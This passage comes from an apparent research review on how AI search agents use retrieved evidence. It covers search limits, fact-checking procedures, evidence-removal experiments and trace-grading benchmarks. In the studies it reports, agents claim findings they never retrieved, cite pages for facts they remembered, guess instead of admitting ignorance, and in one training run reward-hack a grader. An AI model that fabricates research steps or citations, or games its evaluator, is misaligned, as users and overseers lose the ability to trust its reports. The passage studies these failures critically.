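On Liang and colleagues' measure, the first search in a run scored 1.18 on single-hop questions and the second only 0.24. On multi-hop questions, the first three searches scored 0.91, 0.68 and 0.31. The agent had learned to search more on multi-hop questions, where later searches scored higher, averaging 2.4 searches compared with 1.3 on single-hop questions.

*AutoSearch* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had to make a fixed number of searches. On Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset, one search gave close to the best accuracy. On the multi-hop dataset Bamboogle, accuracy increased up to three searches and then fell.

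McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models a limit of one, two or three searches, or no limit on searches at all. An overall cap on the text each model could generate applied throughout. The researchers told the models how much of their budget was left, and removed the search tool when the searches ran out. These are the percentages of correct answers on HotpotQA, as judged by another model:

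| Model | 1 search | 2 | 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.4 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 48.2 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 65.3 |

Average accuracy across the six models rises from 56% to 71%, then to 75%, and stays at 75% with no limit on searches. McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off at about three searches.

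The plateau holds on average, but not for every model. Without a search limit, o4-mini gained another six points, while Qwen lost five. With about 500 questions per dataset, a change of two or three points could be chance, but o4-mini's gain probably isn't. On TriviaQA, which mostly asks for single facts, DeepSeek V3 went from 71% with three searches to 86% without a limit. Three searches is therefore a reasonable default for short factual questions, but more can still improve accuracy. These results are weak evidence about research questions on which commercial agents search for tens of minutes.

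The one-search column also isn't quite single-pass retrieval, because the model wrote its own query instead of searching with the original question. The paper doesn't report a closed-book score, so the table shows how much the second and third searches add but not how much the first does.

Improving the search tool can help more than allowing further searches. The same researchers started with a keyword search and no limit on the number of queries. Adding a search by meaning raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 6.4 points on average. Adding a model that reordered the results and kept the best five brought the total gain to 9.3 points. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the search tool to prefer passages that had led an agent to the right final answer. Their agents then answered more questions correctly with fewer queries. The choice of commercial search service can also change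 which questions an agent gets right, even when the total stays the same.

A limit on the number of searches is crude because it doesn't determine whether the agent searches at the right moments, which is what matters. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two trained agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, on four multi-hop datasets. For every search, they asked the agent to answer the query from memory and the text it had already seen. R1-Searcher answered correctly for 20% of its searches and Search-R1 for 28%.

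Skipping a needed search is more serious than running a needless one, because it often puts a false statement into the answer instead of just wasting money and time. When the agents wrote a step without searching, the information in it was wrong 63% of the time for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1.

Whether a search is needed also depends on its purpose. If a model already knows Ida Renn's date of birth, looking it up doesn't make the answer more accurate, but it gives the reader a page to check. Training an agent to skip such searches makes it cheaper to run but may make its answers harder to verify.

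### More searching in fact-checking

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra searches help a model judge claims, and recorded whether the necessary evidence reached it. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 written to be difficult from its successor, FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which collects real-world claims with evidence from the web. Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, controlled the searches and then judged each claim from at most eight passages.

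The researchers compared five procedures:

- A single pass, with the claim itself as the query.
- A gate, where the model decides whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact.
- A ledger, where the model first writes up to three questions, searches for each and then follows up on those still open.
- A dependency controller, which plans up to four steps and puts the answer to one into the query for the next.
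- A tool agent, which chooses its own searches, decides what to read and stops when it wants to, within limits.

Each was first tested on a small collection of documents. For FEVER and FEVER 2.0 these held only 46 and 52 passages, and for AVeriTeC each claim had its own handful of questions and answers written by the dataset's annotators. Almost any search would find the evidence. This was deliberate, because it shows which errors remain when evidence is easy to find. All but the dependency controller were then tested on the full collections, which were about 21 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order.

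| Procedure | Small collections | Full collections | Model calls per claim (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 81 / 74 / 65 | 62 / 57 / 36 | about 1 |
| Gate | 81 / 69 / 65 | 65 / 56 / 34 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Ledger | 81 / 70 / 64 | 63 / 57 / 37 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 80 / 67 / 65 | 66 / 52 / 42 | 7.7 to 10.9 |
| Dependency controller | 67 / 52 / 45 | not run | |

With the small collections, a single pass gave the model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other procedures made two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain. The dependency controller, which works most like the Halden Library run, did much worse. Its plans or intermediate answers often broke the required format, and the researchers then counted the whole attempt as a failure.

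Most of the single pass's errors happened after the search. It got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and in 56 of these cases the model had complete evidence. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule in the surrounding software changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. More searching would not have corrected this error, but a user who saw the model's reasoning could have.

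Rules like this one, which overrule a verdict that lacks proper backing, reduced the number of correct verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. A program that called every claim false would get 66. When the researchers gave ten models identical evidence, all ten sometimes declined to decide claims that had a definite answer, but the researchers had not checked whether the evidence was complete.

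With the full collections, the single pass lost 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC, and no other procedure recovered the loss. The details don't quite support the conclusion that extra searching fails even when evidence is hard to find.

On the Wikipedia claims that had evidence, the single pass was about as accurate with the full collections as with the small ones. It got 56 of 66 right on FEVER, compared with 57 with the small collection, and 45 of 62 on FEVER 2.0, compared with 44. Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from claims where the correct verdict was "not enough information". The model got 49 of those 65 right with the small collections and 14 with the full ones. The small collections often contained nothing on the subject, which made the correct verdict easy to reach. With all of Wikipedia available, the search returned related pages and the model usually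 gave a definite verdict. The researchers didn't assess whether those verdicts were justified.

The AVeriTeC result has a different problem, because the type of evidence changed along with the size of the collection. The model had to work from web pages instead of answers written by annotators. For 60 of the 99 claims that cited a web page, at least one cited page was missing from the archive, so no search could have found all the original evidence.

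Still, for 19 of the Wikipedia claims, a second search could have found complete evidence that was in the full collection but that the single pass hadn't delivered to the model. But the gate and the ledger added complete evidence for at most three claims per dataset. The tool agent, which searched the most, gave the model complete evidence less often than the single pass did.

Small differences in the table may be noise. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single pass on the full collections, the model received the same request for 292 of 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. They then repeated the comparison with a more stable setup, and the gate scored 1 to 4 points higher than the single pass. It corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, but used more than twice as many model calls. The ledger and the tool agent still showed no clear gain.

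The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, which could have affected the comparison, so they also tested the single pass and the tool agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. The tool agent got 54.2% right and the single pass 55.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better for the tool agent, so the agent is unlikely to give this model a large benefit on claims like these.

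That is good evidence against running extra searches in this setting, but weaker evidence about multi-hop questions. Even among 21 million passages, one search found complete evidence for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that had any, which suggests that most of them didn't require the agent to discover another fact first. A larger model might also plan its searches better and make better use of the results.

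### Which questions and models gain from more steps

A search can be hard without being multi-hop. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether systems can find the papers that inspired a piece of new research, and search agents did no better on it than a plain search tool. About half of the right papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. Of those that did, about two-thirds came from the first search, which used the question as written, and follow-up searches added few. This makes sense if the first results contain no clue about what to search for next. In the Lost Gravity example, by contrast, the manufacturer's name provides that clue.

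Extra steps also help only if the model can use them. Search-R1's lead over a single search was 12.7 points with the seven-billion-parameter model, but at most 6.6 points with a three-billion-parameter one. With IRCoT, even the smallest model tested (0.2 billion parameters) found better paragraphs by searching in steps, but didn't give better answers.

Above that level, searching can partly make up for a weaker model. Trivedi and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model using IRCoT beat GPT-3, a model 58 times larger, when GPT-3 searched only once. In McCleary and Ghawaly's tests on HotpotQA, Qwen 3 14B reached 75% when it could plan ahead and search without a limit, while o4-mini reached 70% with one search. But o4-mini reached 86% with just one more search.

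None of the models in these comparisons is close to the frontier of late 2026, and it isn't clear whether a frontier model would gain more or less from searching. A stronger model remembers more facts, so it has less need to search, and models can answer even some BrowseComp questions from memory. But it is also likely to write better queries and make fewer mistakes with what it finds, which would make each search more useful. Compared with the models tested, it would probably gain less from searching on old Wikipedia questions and more on obscure or recent facts.

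Comparing a model's scores with and without tools wouldn't show whether searching in steps improves accuracy. The tools may include code execution as well as search, and even if search is the only tool, the comparison leaves out a version of the model that searches once.

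## Experiments that remove, supply or degrade the evidence

A correct answer doesn't show where the model got it. In the Halden run, the agent opened a biographical dictionary that gives Ida Renn's birth date as 14 October 1921. The model may have taken the date from that page, or it may have learned it in training and used the page only as a citation. The score and the log would be the same in both cases.

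A researcher can separate the two cases by changing the page. Suppose she edits the dictionary entry to read 1931 and reruns the agent from that point with everything else the same. If the agent calculates 1968 − 1931 = 37, it took the year from the page. If it still answers 47, it took the year from somewhere else, most likely its own memory. Experiments like this test the last of the four conditions above, that the steps determine the result.

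A single rerun can mislead, because language models sometimes respond differently to identical input, as they did in the repeated fact-checking test. The useful quantity is therefore a difference:

effect of the evidence = P(answer changes | evidence altered) − P(answer changes | evidence left alone)

*Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, includes this control. It compares replays with the retrieved frames intact to replays with those frames scrambled.

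### Removing the documents that support the answer

Fan and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, tested whether search agents discover answers or mostly confirm what they already know. They first had six models try to answer BrowseComp questions from memory, without tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of the questions, even though they are meant to be hard even with web access.

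The researchers then gave the models a search tool over BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, after deleting every document that supported the answer. All six models did worse than they had closed-book, with no search tool. On average, the share of questions they solved fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax fell to 8.0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents search mainly to confirm their own guesses. They think a robust agent would discount the useless results and keep a plausible answer. But dropping an answer that a search fails to support is sometimes the right thing to do. Let p be the probability that the remembered answer is right, and r the probability that a search finds support for it if it is. If searches never find support for wrong answers, then

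P(right | no support found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The average closed-book score suggests a p of about 0.26, which is generous because the score allows four attempts. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) provides a rough guide to r. On BrowseComp-Plus, one of the paper's two agents retrieved the page with the answer about half the time, and the other did so about a quarter of the time. After a failed search, the remembered answer has a 15% chance of being right if r = 0.5 and a 21% chance if r = 0.25.

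A failed search is only weak evidence against the remembered answer, but that answer was probably wrong even before the search. If it has a 15% chance of being right, giving it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.18 times as much harm as a right answer does good. BrowseComp doesn't penalise wrong answers, so guessing can't lower the score, but many users would rather be told that the agent found nothing.

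The two conditions also had different instructions. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain. The standard search prompt, which most of the models received, told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the 20-point drop may therefore come from agents declining to answer. The rest may come from agents being misled by documents still in the collection that looked relevant but didn't help. Being misled would be a real failure, but Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the lost answers became wrong and how many became refusals.

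Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, do report that split, on easier questions. They tested models on 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages with and without those that contain the answer. With the passages available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54% correct. Without them, the two models did roughly what Fan and colleagues recommend and were wrong more often than right: they got 37% right from memory, got 46% wrong and declined to answer only 1% of the time. The wrong answers may be somewhat overcounted, because the scoring relied on matching text.

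Telling an agent that the search has failed helps some models much more than others. When the search tool returned a short message that it had found nothing reliable, three smaller models went from declining 24% of unanswerable questions to declining 84%, while Sonnet and Opus went from 1% to 3%. Instructing Sonnet and Opus at the start to answer "unknown" if they had no evidence worked better, but raised the share only to 17%.

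Training can make this worse. Search-R1's reward scores admitting ignorance no higher than a wrong guess, and a guess may be right. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that when evidence was missing, a model declined to answer 47% of the time before training with the Search-R1 method and between 3% and 14% of the time afterwards.

### Queries that start from a guess

Fan and colleagues also traced where the agents' queries came from. They counted a query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if that information first appeared in a search result. In the Halden run, the query "Ida Renn architect born" is retrieval-originated because the name came from a local history page. For every model, more than half of the queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% late in the runs.

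This is good evidence that the agents were testing their own hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they were searching badly. BrowseComp questions describe something through a set of obscure clues, so it is sensible to think of candidates and check them, and a human expert might do the same. The danger is that the agent keeps checking its own candidates when the search results suggest a different answer.

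In the same study, when a search returned a document supporting the answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time, from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This measure misses cases where an agent came back to a document later or relied on it without mentioning it, so the figures probably understate how much the evidence influenced the agents.

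### Questions too recent to remember

To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as minor film releases and software vulnerabilities. They discarded any question that one of three human testers could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, every model scored below 2%.

With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the models' individual drops range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 29. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions aren't obviously harder to answer by searching.

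The drop suggests that prior knowledge contributes a lot to BrowseComp scores, but it doesn't establish that the agents had been recalling the answers and only checking them. Knowing a subject also helps an agent choose search terms and recognise promising leads, which is harder when the questions are about obscure recent events.

Differences in memory also don't explain the differences between models very well. If they did, MiniMax should have lost the most, because its closed-book score was almost twice that of any other model in the evidence-removal test. It lost 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 lost 34.1 with a closed-book score of only 23.3%. The claim that BrowseComp rankings no longer predict performance is also too strong, because the rank correlation between the two tests was fairly high, at 0.74. The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart was 0.87, but with 11 models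 that difference could easily be chance.

### Deleting one document at a time

Removing all the evidence shows whether an agent depends on it as a whole. To find out which documents matter, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, deleted them one by one. Their agent, built on the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with at most four searches each. For each document the agent had read, the researchers restored the run to that point, removed the document and let the agent continue. They then compared the new run with the original on three measures:

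- Answer: the original answer's F1 score minus the new one's.
- Next query: how highly the next search ranked the paragraphs needed for the answer in the original run, minus the same score in the new run.
- Effort: the number of turns in the new run minus the number in the original.

A positive difference means the document helped. The researchers rescaled each measure from 0 to 1 and added the results. A document whose removal changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so they treated any document scoring above 1.4 as useful to the run. Separately, they tested whether each document improved the answer of a model given only the question and that document.

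For one question, the agent had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills to help with global warming. An early search returned a passage identifying Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention a party, so it is useless alone, but it supplies the name for the next query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence. By their measures, 35.7% of the documents the agent read were useful to the run but useless alone.

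That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the model that read each one alone, so nearly all of the roughly 36.9% that scored above 1.4 were bound to count as bridge evidence. If the two kinds of usefulness were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.967 × 0.369, or about 35.6%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out and say that their real finding is the lack of any relationship between the two. When they replaced the single-document test with ordinary search-engine scores, the share of bridge documents was 27.2%, though this excluded more than half of the data.

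A more basic problem with the 36.9% is that the researchers don't report a control in which they replay the run without deleting anything. They used settings that make the model's output nearly repeatable, but removing even an irrelevant paragraph changes the input and can send the agent in another direction, so some runs will get worse by chance and others better. The results look much like this. Deleting a document made answers slightly better on average, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effects of individual deletions varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.41). An unknown share of the "useful" documents may therefore have got their scores by chance.

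Deleting a document can also fail to show that the agent used it if another document contains the same information. In the Hawaii example, the agent's first search also returned a passage stating that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. The agent could have learned both the name and the party from that passage alone. Deleting the other passage would then have little effect, even if the agent had taken the name from the deleted passage.

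The idea of bridge evidence is still plausible, and a separate test partly supports it. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. But the test couldn't show that these names came from bridge documents in particular. Names from bridge documents appeared in the next query slightly less often than names from documents classed as useless.

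The Lingle passage gives users a reason to read the log as well as the citations. An answer that cites only a page about Lingle's party leaves out the page that identified the governor. If the omitted page had named the wrong person, the citation would still support the claim about that person's party.

### Citations for remembered facts

Other experiments edit the facts, as in the Renn example. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or other value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims kept the original value, so those claims came from the model's memory. The four larger models cited sources for 89% to 100% of these remembered claims, about as often as for claims taken from the passages.

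These results are for single-pass retrieval with small models. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested search agents trained with reinforcement learning and found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. The agents did no better than the model they were trained from. This isn't surprising, because a correct answer earns the same reward whatever it cites.

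In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, how often a model answered from memory instead of the page depended on how believable the page's false value was. When they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, a seven-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, it did so 16.3% of the time. A high rate isn't always a fault, since a model should reject a page that says a modern architect was born in 1750. The test shows which source the model follows when memory and page disagree. When they agree, as they usually do in normal use, the model could be relying on either or both.

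Abbas and colleagues also found that an automatic check of whether the passages supported a claim couldn't distinguish remembered claims from the rest. They argue that no such check could, because a model answering from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is true of unedited passages, but in their experiment the cited passage no longer contained the value the model gave. A careful reader would have spotted the mismatch, so the failure was at least partly due to the automatic checker.

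### Supplying the evidence an agent missed

Pagadala and colleagues did the reverse, supplying models with the evidence needed to correct a wrong answer. They recorded wrong answers that each model had given from memory, then put each one into a new conversation as the assistant's earlier reply ("The answer is..."), followed by passages that contained the right answer. For comparison, they gave the same model the same passages without the earlier reply. This part of the study used four open models and 709 questions, and the models did no searching.

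The effect was large only for Nemotron, whose accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points, from 73.2% to 57.2%. The other three models lost between 0 and 2 points. When a user instead stated the wrong answer with certainty and asked for confirmation, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6, though gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

The earlier answer had much more influence when the models lacked good evidence. When the passages were on topic but didn't contain the right answer, 82% of the models' definite answers repeated the earlier one. Most of these models could therefore correct a mistake when they had the evidence, but getting the evidence to them was harder.

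To study that part, the researchers gave Nemotron and Qwen3.5 a search tool and intervened at different stages. In one condition, they put the page containing the answer at the top of the first results, showing its title and a short preview, and left the agent to open it. In another, they put the decisive passage directly into the agent's input. The table gives percentages of runs, first without and then with the earlier wrong answer in the conversation.

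| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided: page with the answer appeared in results | 42 / 31 | 44 / 44 |
| Unaided: agent opened a decisive source | 19 / 8 | 24 / 32 |
| Page placed first: agent opened a decisive source | 38 / 46 | 40 / 36 |
| Passage delivered: correct answer | 46 / 35 | 92 / 84 |

Even with the right page at the top of the list, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Giving the agents the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. This comparison is well designed because both groups received extra text and only its content differed. However, the gains are uncertain because the test used only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. The 95% interval for Nemotron's gain runs from 7.7 to 40.0 points.

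Nemotron gained less partly because it often didn't finish. In 19 of the 51 runs in which it had the decisive passage from the start, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, and then returned no answer even when asked for one. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were right. With the same passages and no search tool, Nemotron had been right 89% of the time. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have contributed to the failures. The scoring program also rejected answers in bold type, but accepting them would have added only four correct answers.

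A related test asked agents 100 questions without giving them any passages. Increasing the number of results per search from 5 to 20 raised the share of answer-bearing pages listed in their results by 8.6 points. But the agents didn't open those pages more often, and accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

An agent can also open the right page and still miss the passage it needs. *AtlasNav* (2026) traces evidence in BrowseComp-Plus runs from search result to opened document to decisive passage, and reports losses at each stage. When an agent reached all the evidence, its accuracy was above 90%. Some of that accuracy may be due to evidence being easier to find for easier questions, so the delivery experiment is the better guide to what the evidence itself contributes.

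### Documents that are irrelevant, false or suspicious

In the experiments so far, the evidence was mostly either present or absent, but in *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested what agents do with bad evidence. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one new document for each query. They controlled whether the document was relevant, true and seemed to come from a trustworthy site. They ran 12 systems on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

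When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1 gave wrong answers 79% of the time, up from 20% with good documents, but the GPT-5 models in the test mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of attempts.

False documents led to more wrong answers than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered wrongly in 34% of runs when all the documents were irrelevant and 59% when they were all false. Relying on prior knowledge kept some answers correct, although Fan and colleagues treat it as a weakness. With only false documents on the subject, GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, close to the 66% it achieved without search.

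Without search, none of the systems scored above 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, whereas Fan and colleagues report 20% to 45% for larger models. Whether a benchmark tests search or memory therefore depends on the model being tested.

When the documents were accurate but came from obviously unreliable sites, Search-R1's accuracy stayed at about 80%. The agent was right only because the researchers had kept the facts true. Some other systems were more cautious. GPT-5-mini at its high setting used up its searches without answering in 63% of runs, compared with 32% when the sites looked trustworthy.

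Rousseau and colleagues also checked 15,400 reasoning steps for signs that the agents had noticed a problem. Search-R1 almost never expressed doubt about a document. SpiqaDR, a small agent the researchers trained, pointed out irrelevant documents in 80% to nearly 100% of the sampled steps when every document was irrelevant, but it still gave wrong answers in 52% of those runs. A warning in the stated reasoning is useful to a reader, but the agent may ignore it.

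The artificial documents limit how far these results apply to the real web. Some of the false ones were absurd, such as a page describing Debussy as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. When people checked a sample of 50 documents, 13 of their 69 judgements on the supposedly accurate ones were "false". Each search also returned only one document, so an agent couldn't compare several results at once.

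### What a found or opened page tells the user

If a page appears in the search results, the user knows only that the search tool offered it to the agent, usually with a title and preview. In Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, agents often left the best page unopened. If the log shows that the agent opened the page, some of its text probably reached the model, but perhaps not the part that matters. In the same experiment, the software cut pages off after 6,000 characters. To check whether the model could have read a particular sentence, a user needs the retrieved text, which many products don't show.

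Users can't tell from the retrieved text alone whether the answer depended on it. They could test this by editing the text and rerunning the agent several times, but commercial products generally don't let them do so.

The log is better at showing where an answer did not come from. If nothing the agent retrieved mentions the opening date of the Halden Library, the model must have supplied the date from memory or guessed it. The log can therefore expose false statements in the reasoning. When Chandradevan and colleagues made the search tool return only refusals, Search-R1 reported findings it had not retrieved in 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer. In one run, it wrote "I found out that..." after four refusals in a row. The reasoning alone would look like ordinary research, but the log shows that the agent had received no documents.

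A user can still check a fact. If a reliable dictionary gives Renn's date of birth as 14 October 1921, the user has good reason to believe it, whether the model got the date from that entry or from its training data. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it didn't produce, which goes too far for a fact like this.

The difference matters when the page and the model's memory disagree. Suppose the dictionary gave the year as 1920 when the model was trained, but has since corrected it. An agent working from memory could open the corrected entry, cite it and still say 1920. A user would notice the error by reading the entry, but not by checking only that the agent opened it.

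## Checking recorded searches step by step

The experiments in the previous section changed what an agent read to see how that affected its answer. Most people who want to check an answer can't do that because they only have the trace. Other researchers have also worked only from traces, grading the steps of each recorded run by hand or with another language model.

### Three relations between steps

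Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, asked whether each part of a trace fits the part before it. They define three relations:

- Thought to query: the query follows from a gap in the agent's knowledge that the previous thought stated or implied.
- Retrieved text to thought: the thought after a search is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the text that the search returned.
- Thought to answer: the answer follows from the last thought before it.

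The Halden Library run does fairly well on these tests despite its wrong answer. Each query follows from the thought before it. The last thought and the answer both contain the number 47, so the third relation also holds.

The second relation is harder to judge. After reading the biographical dictionary, the agent writes only "Next, the date the library opened." A strict grader might mark this down for ignoring the date of birth, although the agent uses that date later. The mistake is in the last thought, "1968 − 1921 = 47", which doesn't follow from the two full dates. A grader who checked only that both years appear in the retrieved text would miss it.

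Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the first two relations. For the third, a program checked whether the answer's wording appeared in the last thought. The table gives their results in percent for Search-R1 and ReSearch, two agents whose training rewards the final answer and not the quality of the reasoning.

| | Correct answers | Thought to query | Text to thought | Thought to answer |
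|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, Natural Questions | 48.0 | 93.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| ReSearch, Natural Questions | 39.6 | 86.9 | 70.7 | 87.7 |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |

Both agents usually searched for what they had said they needed, but they were much worse at reasoning from the results. On HotpotQA, in more than 40% of the thoughts after a search, the agents ignored the retrieved text, contradicted it or added something unsupported.

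The rates depend on the grading method. For the third relation, whether the answer follows from the thought, Search-R1's rate on HotpotQA fell from 77.4% with word matching to 46.1% when the grader was a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. The researchers preferred word matching because the grading model often rejected short answers that did follow from the thought.

Xu and colleagues call all three relations forms of faithfulness, but a trace can satisfy them without being faithful in the sense of having produced the answer. For example, the agent in the Halden run may have remembered 47 and added the subtraction afterwards, and a grader who sees only the trace can't tell. Xu and colleagues note that intermediate steps don't necessarily reveal what caused an output. Testing whether a trace produced the answer takes experiments like the deletions described earlier.

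A low score doesn't prove that the agent ignored the evidence, either. One version of Search-R1, trained with an extra reward for correct formatting, got 43.6% of HotpotQA questions right, about the same as the ordinary version. But it satisfied the text-to-thought relation only 23.6% of the time. After reading documents, it often planned the next query without commenting on what it had read. Since its accuracy didn't drop, it was probably using the documents without writing about them.

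### Rewarding the relations in training

Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 again with rewards for two of the relations:

R = R(correct answer) + 0.05 · R(text to thought) + 0.02 · R(thought to answer)

The researchers left out the thought-to-query relation because the agents already did well on it. Having Claude grade every run during training would have been too slow and expensive, so they trained a smaller model to imitate its text-to-thought judgements. On 100 examples labelled by one of the researchers, the smaller model's judgements matched the labels 91% of the time.

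These are the averages over seven datasets, in percent:

| Rewards | Correct answers | Thought to query | Text to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1 | 84.6 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and text to thought | 44.7 | 84.2 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and thought to answer | 43.9 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| All three | 44.5 | 85.6 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The gain in the text-to-thought relation is less impressive because the model that supplied the reward also graded the results. An agent trained to satisfy a grader should score better with that grader, even if its reasoning is no better. The six-point rise in the thought-to-answer rate is more encouraging, because the researchers rewarded only the text-to-thought relation.

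Overall accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points. The gain probably isn't due to chance in a single training run, since three repeats with the text-to-thought reward scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. But the paper's explanation, that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, doesn't match the results on individual datasets well. With the text-to-thought reward, the relation it targets improved by 17 points on Natural Questions, while accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the relation improved by 0.5 points and accuracy by 4.2.

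The timing of the reward also mattered. In the runs above, the researchers rewarded only answers at first and phased in the other rewards later. When they applied the text-to-thought reward from the start, the score for that relation reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They interpreted this as reward hacking, meaning that the agent learned to score well with the grader instead of reasoning better. The result could also reflect a real trade-off between explaining each step and finding the answer.

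### Grounding, recovering and assessing

The three relations compare neighbouring steps, but an agent also has to decide what to do after a bad search and when to stop. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench to study these decisions. Three experts labelled 190 traces containing more than 1,800 steps. For each reasoning step, they recorded its purpose, such as making a plan or combining information, and whether the retrieved text supported the step. They labelled each query as new, refined, a follow-up or a repeat, and judged whether each set of search results was clear and sufficient.

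The researchers started with 12 kinds of label, then dropped or merged those that the experts applied inconsistently, leaving eight. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 between the experts and 0.73 between GPT-4.1-mini and the experts. The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to label 28,493 more traces.

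They score three abilities:

- An agent grounds its reasoning if the retrieved text supports every factual claim in a step. The score is the share of reasoning steps that pass.
- An agent recovers if it gets from poor search results to clear and sufficient ones. The score tracks how many runs have done so by each turn.
- An agent assesses its evidence well if it answers when the evidence is clear and sufficient, and only then.

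For the third ability, they give the evidence E at each turn one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, and calculate a calibration error:

CE = Σₖ P(E = k) · |P(answer | E = k) − ideal(k)|

The ideal is 1 when k = 2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that always answers when it has good evidence, and never without it, has an error of zero.

All the agents below use the same seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last four are versions trained by reinforcement learning.

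| Agent | F1 of answers | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
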